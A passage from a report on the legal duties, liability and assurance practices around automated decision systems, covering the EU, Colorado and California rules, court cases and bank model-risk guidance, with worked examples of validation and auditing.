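A second ruling concerned the explanation a customer is owed for an automated decision. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises this as a duty to explain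 the procedure and principles rather than disclose the algorithm. For most customers, a statement that an unpaid €300 bill took their score below the minimum would be much more useful than a list of 200 weights, because they could check whether the bill was theirs. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator to assess, according to Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

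Colorado and California draw the line in different places, under rules that both start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two. California's rules cover software that substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law also covers software that only guides or assists a decision, provided it "materially influences" the result. Applied to a loan refusal, the three tests would probably come out like this:

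| | Software refuses alone | Officer confirms nearly every recommendation | Officer weighs the score with other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22 | Covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered | Covered if the score affected the outcome |
| California | Covered | Covered unless the officer really analyses each case | Not covered |

Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an AI output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. An effect on the outcome is hard to prove for a single refusal, because the decision-maker might have refused anyway. Draft rules from October 2026 therefore presume material influence whenever the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. Ogletree, a law firm,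 explains that a deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that a suitably knowledgeable person with decision-making authority independently reviewed substantial other information, and that this information also supported the outcome.

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful officer and an accurate model will often agree. They will, but a lender can measure how much the software influences its officers. If officers agree with the software on 85% of applications when they can't see its scores and on 97% when they can, the scores change at least 12 decisions in every 100. Only the lender can run that test, and only the lender has the records of each case, so it seems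 reasonable to make the lender rebut the presumption.

### What vendors and deployers must do

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for advisory systems apply to uses it classes as high-risk. These include scoring people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants, assessing claims to essential public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. The credit-scoring category excludes systems used to detect financial fraud.

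Articles 9 to 15 set requirements that the system's vendor must meet. The vendor must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its training data, and write technical documentation. The system must log events automatically and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which the vendor must declare in the instructions. It must allow people to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The article on human oversight mentions automation bias but sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so deployers that want to know whether their oversight works still have to measure it.

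Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the vendor's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system in use and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the system appears to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend its use and tell the vendor and the regulator. The deployer must also keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

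None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law from July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A private company's system that is on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so some old scoring models may remain exempt for years.

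The Colorado AI Act of 2024 would have required vendors and deployers to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced the law before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Levi and Ghaemmaghami report in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that the new law drops this duty of care, along with the requirements to conduct annual impact assessments and maintain a risk management programme.

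From January 2027, a deployer must give notice that it uses a covered system, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then have wrong personal data corrected, but not a prediction or score, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output, which would be hard to do in two minutes per case.

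Vendors must give deployers instructions for monitoring and review, describe the system's known limitations, and report material updates. Vendors and deployers must both keep records for at least three years, much longer than the EU's minimum for logs.

Colorado has not yet settled some details. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft that officials have since revised, would require specific reasons for a refusal. A lender could cite the applicant's credit score and length of employment, but not its own "internal standards". If a risk score was a main reason, the notice would have to include the score, such as 82 out of 100, and the data behind it. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office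 must adopt the final rules before 1 January 2027.

The Colorado law has large exemptions. Most of it doesn't apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including hospitals and health insurers, except in decisions about jobs and financial assistance. It would therefore do little for patients like those in the nH Predict case. The law also excludes fraud prevention and treats insurers covered by the state's separate insurance rules as compliant.

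Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a first offender normally gets 60 days to fix the problem, unless it broke the law knowingly. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

A lawsuit has also delayed enforcement. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the original act, and the federal government moved to join the case. The resulting court order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, also covers the replacement law. It bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after that ruling. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported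 on 8 October that the suit was continuing and enforcement remained suspended. In late November Zweifel-Keegan still expected the law to take effect on 1 January, so companies may have duties under it before anyone can punish breaches.

### Who pays for the harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

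A claimant would find it very hard to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage without the vendor's records. Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows they are likely. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

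If a software update stops a hospital's sepsis alerts overnight and a patient suffers organ damage, the software has fairly clearly malfunctioned. A defect is harder to prove if the software works as designed and still misses the patient. A model with 60% sensitivity misses 40 of every 100 sepsis cases, so one missed case doesn't prove a defect. The patient would have to argue that 60% was too low, or that the vendor had promised more.

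Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data that they don't use professionally. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves. A retailer whose software orders 10,000 too many coats therefore has no claim, and neither does a person who has to pay more for a loan.

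Other laws can cover some of these losses. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicant Derek Mobley alleges that software sold by Workday screened out applicants because of race, age and disability. Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, and one rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions, a defence similar to SCHUFA's.

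In July 2024 a federal court in California let a case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. On the facts alleged, the employers had delegated part of a traditional hiring task to the software, which recommended some candidates and rejected others. The judge distinguished this from a spreadsheet that only sorts applicants as an employer instructs. In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither order decided whether the software discriminates.

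Colorado's SB 26-189 voids contract clauses that would shield a vendor or deployer from liability for its own part in illegal discrimination, such as a clause requiring customers to cover the damages a vendor owes for its part. Courts must instead divide the fault between the two. The vendor is not liable under this provision if the deployer used the system in a way that the vendor had not intended, documented or marketed.

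Deployers have had less success in blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline's web page on the discount stated the opposite, and Air Canada refused the refund, arguing that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to trust one page more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning seems sound for any company that advises customers under its own name.

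### When a deployer sues its vendor

A deployer that loses money has to show what the vendor promised, that the system fell short, and that the shortfall caused the loss. *When Predictive AI Fails in the Wild* (Scott, 2025) gives the example of a clothing retailer that buys a tool to recommend sizes, hoping to reduce returns. The retailer sees many returns among customers who use the tool and concludes that the tool is defective.

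The contract may not specify whether the tool should predict the size a customer is likely to buy, the size they are likely to keep, or the size that fits best. Customers also return clothes because of the colour, the fabric or a late delivery. Those who ask for a size recommendation are often unsure of their size, so they might return more clothes than other customers even with good advice.

A randomised test would separate these effects. Suppose the retailer shows the tool to 10,000 visitors and hides it from another 10,000. Each item a customer keeps earns $20, and each return costs $10.

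| | Orders | Returned | Kept | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tool | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 750 | $12,500 |
| With the tool | 1,200 | 330 (27.5%) | 870 | $14,100 |
| With the tool, at a promised return rate of 20% | 1,200 | 240 (20%) | 960 | $16,800 |

The return rate rose, but the retailer made $1,600 more because the tool persuaded hesitant customers to buy. Whether the retailer has suffered a loss depends on what the vendor promised. If the vendor only promised to supply the tool with reasonable care, the retailer has probably lost nothing. If the vendor guaranteed a 20% return rate, the retailer is $2,700 worse off than it should be, since contract law usually aims to put the buyer in the position it would have been in had the promise been kept.

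A vendor can often blame distribution shift. For example, its model may have passed a test on last year's orders before the retailer started selling swimwear or attracted new customers with a promotion. Scott writes that shift can support either side, depending on the contract. If the vendor promised a fixed model tested under stated conditions, a big change in the business weakens the retailer's claim. If it promised a system fit for live use, it may have been responsible for detecting shift. A vendor that knew the retailer changed its stock every season would struggle to argue that a new season was unforeseeable.

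Other failures can be mistaken for a bad model. For example, the website may match a correct recommendation to the wrong garment or show it after the customer has already chosen. Scott therefore advises lawyers to ask for website logs, model versions and size charts as well as the contract and test reports. A buyer can avoid much of this dispute by agreeing with the vendor in advance on the outcome, the test population, the minimum performance and who pays for monitoring. Even then, many software contracts limit damages to the fees paid, so a vendor with a $20,000 cap might owe only that much for a $500,000 loss.

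### One wrongly refused loan

Suppose a woman in Germany applies for a €10,000 loan. A credit agency has recorded another person's unpaid debt under her name, so the bank's software recommends refusing the loan. An officer confirms the refusal within a minute. She borrows elsewhere and pays €900 more in interest.

| Law | What it offers her | Where it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | An explanation, human review, corrected data and possibly compensation | Article 22 may not apply if the officer really weighed other evidence |
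| EU AI Act | A regulator that can investigate and fine, for duties that start in December 2027 | A fine doesn't repay her €900 |
| Product Liability Directive | Nothing | Her loss is purely financial |
| SB 26-189, if she lived in Colorado | A description of the decision, corrected data and, where commercially reasonable, human review | She can't sue under it |
| Discrimination law | Compensation if the refusal was discriminatory | Mixing up two people's records usually isn't |
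| Contract | Little, since she has no contract with the agency or software vendor | The bank has one, but has lost only the profit on one loan |

The GDPR helps her most. Even if Article 22 doesn't apply, she can have the false debt removed, because the regulation requires personal data to be accurate. To recover the €900, she would have to show that a breach of the regulation caused her loss, and the bank might reply that it would have refused her anyway. Rerunning the same version of the model without the debt could show whether that is true, but only if somebody kept that version and her original data.

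An applicant refused a loan would be worse off if the model was wrong than if her data were. If the model overstated the risk for everyone like her, an accurate explanation of the refusal would contain no error that she could point to, and Colorado's right of correction doesn't extend to predictions. A human reviewer with the same file might well agree with the model, so the mistake could last until the bank tried lending to some of the applicants it normally refuses and saw whether they repaid.

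### The case for and against wider duties

That kind of error is the best argument for requiring checks of the whole system, as the duties that Colorado dropped would have done. Its new law mostly applies after an individual has been refused, so a model that wrongly refuses 300 people may lead to 300 separate letters and no investigation. EPIC, a US privacy group, wants stronger rules for Colorado. In October 2026 its lawyer testified that many of the draft rules would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". Letting individuals sue would also reduce dependence on a small enforcement office, though few people would go to court over €900.

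Businesses object to the cost and the timing. Crenshaw asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that this promise doesn't bind the office later. The October draft would make deployers name every source of personal data, including their vendors' sources, and in some cases list within 15 days every third party that holds the relevant data. A small lender that buys its scores may be unable to do this. Crenshaw suggests requiring each firm to name only the supplier it dealt with directly. This would be more workable, but the person seeking the information would have to trace the earlier suppliers themselves.

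Crenshaw also warns that disclosing scores could help fraudsters and competitors work out how a model operates. The risk is real where people can change the facts that the model uses, but a single score reveals much less than the formula. Another proposal, to exempt software that applies fixed cut-offs chosen by people, is harder to defend because Robodebt used fixed rules and issued false debts on a huge scale.

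A duty to test systems need not be expensive. A bank that already monitors its model could report error rates for important groups and review a sample of refusals. But an annual assessment can become a form that nobody reads. Colorado repealed its assessment requirement before it took effect, so there is no record of whether it would have caught any problems. Crenshaw complains that the Department of Law has published no estimate of what the new rules will cost. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to fix a violation.

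## Validation, audit and other assurance practices

Banks have unusually long experience of the kind of checking that Colorado dropped. This practice, called assurance, means producing evidence that a system is fit for a stated use and having somebody independent check it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997. In 2011 it and the Federal Reserve published much broader guidance on managing model risk, known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the regulators withdrew both documents and replaced them with a shorter, looser text, SR 26-2.

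### Deciding which models to check

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, including from decisions based on their output.

Inherent risk comes from the model itself and is higher if the model is complex, depends on many assumptions or uses poor data. Exposure is how important the output is to the bank's decisions, which the bank can measure by, for example, the value of the loans involved. Purpose is what the model is used for, and a model that helps a bank meet regulations or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier. Exposure and purpose together determine materiality. The bank considers both inherent risk and materiality when it judges the overall risk, so it can spend little time on a crude model if its materiality is low.

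Suppose a bank has these three models:

| Model | Inherent risk | Exposure | Purpose | Reasonable oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast of withdrawals from 40 cash machines | Low | Low | Convenience | List it and check occasionally that its role hasn't grown |
| Neural network that scores mortgage applicants | High | $8 billion of loans | Lending | Full validation and frequent monitoring |
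| Short formula for the capital the bank must hold against losses | Low | The whole bank | Regulation | Full validation, even though the formula is simple |

Even an accurate model can carry high risk if staff misuse it, for instance by applying the mortgage model to small businesses.

Model risk in this sense is mostly risk to the bank. The wrongly refused loan in the earlier example hardly affected the bank, so a bank could manage its model risk well and still treat some applicants badly.

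Banks maintain a model inventory, a list of the models they are using or developing, with enough information about each to understand its risks. The inventory also helps with aggregate risk, which arises when several models share data or an assumption. If a credit agency changes how it records late payments, a bank with a good inventory can look up which models use that field. Keeping the list complete is hard. Toye Scott, Stiles and Debata (2022), in *Managing New Technology*, cite a McKinsey estimate that the number of models at large financial institutions grows by as much as 10% to 25% a year.

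### Validation and effective challenge

Validation under SR 26-2 has three components. To check conceptual soundness, a reviewer examines the model's design, including its data, assumptions and method. For the mortgage model, the reviewer might ask whether the training data include a period of falling house prices. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 2,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, the bank should expect about 80 defaults. Chance could explain 85, but 130 would clearly indicate a problem with the model unless something like a factory closure had affected many borrowers at once. Ongoing monitoring repeats such checks as customers, products and markets change.

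Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. SR 26-2 allows exceptions in urgent cases, but the bank should then tell users about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use.

These practices don't help if reviewers can't get anything changed. The guidance therefore calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to stay objective, and the standing to force a change. Moody's rating committees had the standing but mostly lacked the expertise. Lawyers with the relevant expertise questioned Robodebt's averaging but did not stop it.

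The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The bank should learn what it can about the design and the development data, have its own staff or outsiders validate the model, and compare the model's results with actual outcomes once it is in use. It should also document and justify any changes it makes to adapt the model to its business. SR 26-2 doesn't specify what a bank should do if the vendor refuses to answer its questions.

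### What the regulators removed

*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, finds that the new guidance keeps most of the old ideas in a weaker form. The table also includes SS1/23, the British equivalent.

| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | SS1/23 (UK, in effect since 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main audience | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with approval to use their own models to calculate required capital |
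| Fixed rules and simple arithmetic | Included if based on quantitative theory | Excluded | Some of the same checks if important decisions depend on them |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Less important than the rigour of the review | One of five principles |
| A bank that falls short | Could face criticism from examiners | Faces no criticism for that alone | Should plan how to put it right |

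The Federal Reserve wrote in 2011 that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". SR 26-2 drops incentives from the list but still mentions conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them. Orrick also notes that the new text drops the detailed discussion of override analysis. That is a loss, since overrides can make results worse as well as better.

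Excluding fixed rules has the same weakness as the exemption proposed for Colorado, because a system like Robodebt would not count as a model if a bank used it.

In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators explain that they wanted to tailor the guidance to each bank's size and risks, after 15 years of supervisory experience and industry feedback. According to Orrick, examiners and banks had been applying the old guidance more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at small banks. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year. The regulators left generative AI and agentic AI (software that can take actions by itself) out of the 2026 guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving".

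The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 guidance suited language models poorly, but criticises the regulators for removing it without a replacement. It adds that one agent's output often becomes the next one's input, so an error can spread through a whole process with nobody clearly in charge. It asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each of its agents.

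Regulators can still act against unsafe practices, and SR 26-2 tells banks to use their ordinary risk management for the tools it excludes. But each bank has to guess what will satisfy an examiner.

In April, federal regulators promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, acted sooner. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examining AI in September. These matter most for the smaller banks that SR 26-2 largely leaves out. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that attorneys general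 also want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

The OCC then filled part of the gap itself with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November that introduced a framework for bank examiners. The framework covers everyday uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection, because US agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call AI. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying systems by what would happen if they failed, how much authority they have and how closely people watch them. A simple rule-based program that can move money may then need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is a better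 approach than excluding rule-based programs by definition. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no requirements for banks.

The UK has gone in the other direction. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out five principles for banks to treat model risk as a discipline in its own right. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage from weak models. A named senior manager is accountable for the whole arrangement. The authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026) extended the principles to these banks' stress-test models from 16 April 2026, the day before the US regulators published SR 26-2. No public study seems to have compared the British and US approaches, so it is unclear whether the stricter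 British one produces better models or just more paperwork.

### Certificates, frameworks and assurance cases

Toye Scott and colleagues observe that airlines that forecast seat sales and restaurants that forecast orders also have model risk. Few such firms have a regulator who asks about it. Vendors and buyers outside banking rely more on general assurance instruments, which differ in what they certify.

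ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers an organisation's management system for AI. The organisation has to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An outside certification body can check this work and issue a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with yearly visits. The certificate applies to how the organisation manages its AI and is not evidence that any model is accurate. A vendor could measure an AUROC of 0.63 for a model, record it, follow its own procedure for accepting the result and keep its certificate. A buyer should also read the certificate's stated scope, which may leave out the product it wants.

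The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 as voluntary advice, organised under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation can use it to decide who is responsible, describe where and how a system will be used, test the system, and act on the results. The framework offers no certification and NIST doesn't check whether anyone has followed it, so a vendor's claim that its product is "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" is the vendor's own assessment. The framework is still useful as a checklist for people setting up assurance from scratch.

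An assurance case consists of a specific claim about a specific system, with the argument and evidence for it. Engineers have used assurance cases for decades in industries such as nuclear power, railways and aviation. Their main advantage is that critics can see which evidence supports each part of the claim.

### An assurance case for a stock-ordering model

Suppose a retailer claims that its model's weekly orders for 5,000 packaged foods cost less than its buyers' orders did, counting shortages and leftovers. Each unit short costs $6 and each unit left over costs $2, so by the rule derived earlier the best order is the 75th percentile of demand. The argument is that the claim holds if all four statements below are true.

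| Statement | Evidence | Doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model forecasts the 75th percentile correctly or slightly high | Over 26 later weeks, recorded sales exceeded the forecast less than a quarter of the time | Sales can't exceed the stock on the shelf |
| The costs of $6 and $2 are right | The finance department's figures for margins and disposal | A customer who finds an empty shelf may not come back |
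| The model's orders cost less in use | A randomised trial on 500 products over eight weeks | The retailer estimated lost sales from the model's own forecasts |
| Bad data can't trigger a huge order | The software blocked all 40 faulty files in a test | Staff tested only the faults they had thought of |

The greatest weakness is treating recorded sales as demand. For example, a product might have normally distributed weekly demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the buyers always stock 100 units, the shop sells out in half the weeks and records exactly 100 sales in each of them. The recorded sales then have a mean of about 92 and a standard deviation of about 11.7. A model that fits a normal distribution to them puts the 75th percentile at 92 + 0.674 × 11.7, or about 100, so it recommends 100 units again. The best order is 113, the 75th percentile of actual demand.

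The forecast passes its test easily because sales never exceed 100. But the shop runs out in half the weeks instead of a quarter, and shortages and leftovers cost $64 a week instead of $51. The trial may not reveal this either, because its estimate of lost sales comes from the same forecasts. The test and the trial both depend on one untested assumption, so they are not independent evidence for the case's main claim.

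The retailer could test that assumption by stocking 150 units of each of 50 randomly chosen products for eight weeks. For products like this one, the shelf would almost never be empty, so sales would equal demand. The extra leftovers would raise the weekly cost of each product from $64 to about $100, adding about $14,400 over the whole test. If every product the retailer sells had the same problem, correcting it would save $13 a week on each, or $65,000 a week in total.

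An assurance case is only as good as the effort put into finding its faults. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, and so had missed dangers that a careful analysis would have caught. A retailer can reduce this risk cheaply by asking someone outside the project to write the strongest case against the model.

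### Following a process and making better decisions

A signed validation report is evidence that a review took place. Finding out whether the review improved decisions requires comparing results with and without it. Most of the published evidence shows only that reviews took place.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool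 picks good employees.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. An outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

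The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025). The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. About three-quarters of their test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools were misdirected, which may help explain why there were so few complaints. Neither review measured whether candidates received fairer decisions when employers complied.

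Many US hospitals check their predictive models, but the practice is uneven. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. Among those with predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Richer hospitals and those that built their own models were more likely to run these tests. The answers were self-reported, and the survey didn't cover whether testing improved patients' outcomes.

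Local validation can find faults, as the University of Michigan's test of Epic's first sepsis model did. Epic released a better version the following year. The outside test plausibly led to this improvement, though Epic may have planned it anyway.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examines how companies responded to a public audit of software that identifies a person's sex from a photograph. The audit had named three companies whose products made many errors on darker-skinned women. When the researchers repeated the test about a year later, those error rates had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not covered had error rates of 23% and 31% for this group. The companies were not randomly chosen, and public embarrassment is a stronger incentive than a confidential report. The study also measured only the software's errors, not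 the decisions people made with it.

A large bank could get better evidence about the effects of validation by using its own backlog. If 60 models were waiting for validation, it could validate them in random order and compare losses and complaints between the models it had checked and those still waiting. With 60 models, the test would detect only large effects, but it would cost almost nothing.

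### Auditing systems in use

In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that auditors should keep checking a system after deployment, because that is when the data shifts, people use the system in unexpected ways and employees react to it. They treat an audit as a statistical question about whether a system is breaking a stated limit.

Suppose an insurer decides that no more than 10% of its refusals may be wrong. An auditor reviews 100 refusals and finds eight errors. That rate is below the limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%, so the auditor can't yet certify that the insurer is within its limit. If a review of 1,000 refusals finds 80 errors, the interval narrows to between 6.5% and 9.8%, and the auditor can certify compliance because the whole interval is below 10%.

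The method needs a limit that everyone accepts, and Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute over COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, to show why. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did white defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated for both groups. Both were right about the data because they audited different properties. An organisation should therefore choose its criterion before the audit, so that it can't pick one that its system happens to pass.

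The article is a proposal, and it acknowledges large gaps in the methods. For instance, there are no good benchmarks for auditing how people respond to a system's recommendations, although their response often determines whether the advice helps.

### Paid auditors, secret models and later updates

Auditors paid by the firms they audit have a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met pollution limits. The plants also polluted less, which makes this one of the few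 trials to show that better audits changed what the audited firms did.

Pollution is easier to recheck than the quality of a hiring tool, but a regulator or an industry body could copy most of the arrangement, and the random rechecks may be the easiest part to adopt. Inside a bank, validators depend on the same employer as the developers, and SR 26-2 puts less weight on separating them. The regulators have a point that a separate department without technical knowledge is no use, but a bank can still avoid tying validators' bonuses to how quickly models go into service.

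Vendor secrecy limits what an auditor can find. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish between white-box and black-box access. A vendor's own staff have white-box access, which lets them see the model's internals, while outsiders with black-box access can only supply inputs and observe outputs. Trusted auditors often get something in between. Vendors have a legitimate interest in protecting their designs, and an auditor can do a lot without seeing them. The Michigan researchers, for example, needed only Epic's scores and their own hospital's records. But an outsider who finds that a model performs badly may be unable to explain why, so a deployer should ask for confidential access to the list of inputs, the definition of the outcome and the development data.

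Approval also becomes out of date when the vendor changes the model. Repeating a full validation after every small update would be too slow, and the OCC's framework allows banks to adapt their checks to continuously updated models. An organisation can keep a fixed set of old cases and run them through every new version. Suppose 12 of 1,000 stored invoices now get a different recommendation, and all 12 are among the 40 invoices from foreign suppliers. The update has changed the advice for only 1.2% of all the invoices but 30% of that group, and somebody should find out why before it goes live. This check detects changes in the advice, but judging whether the new advice is better still requires data on outcomes.

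### Many organisations relying on one model

Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, all five would refuse only one creditworthy applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model with the same threshold and data, all five would refuse one in ten. Each bank's error rate is 10% in either case, so no bank could discover the difference by validating its own model. Real banks fall between these cases, because they use overlapping records even when their models differ.

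Under SR 26-2, a bank should consider assumptions and data that its own models share, but the guidance doesn't extend this to what the bank shares with its competitors, which regulators are better placed to see. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators are questioning banks about their use of advanced AI models, amid concern about dependence on outside technology providers.

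Sharing a model also has an advantage, because a fault that one customer finds can lead to a correction for all of them, but only if information about the fault is shared. Contracts could require vendors to report serious faults to every customer, and a regulator could keep a list of which banks use which model. Each organisation also needs a fallback in case it has to switch the shared model off. A simple rule may be safer than a second vendor's model that makes many of the same mistakes.
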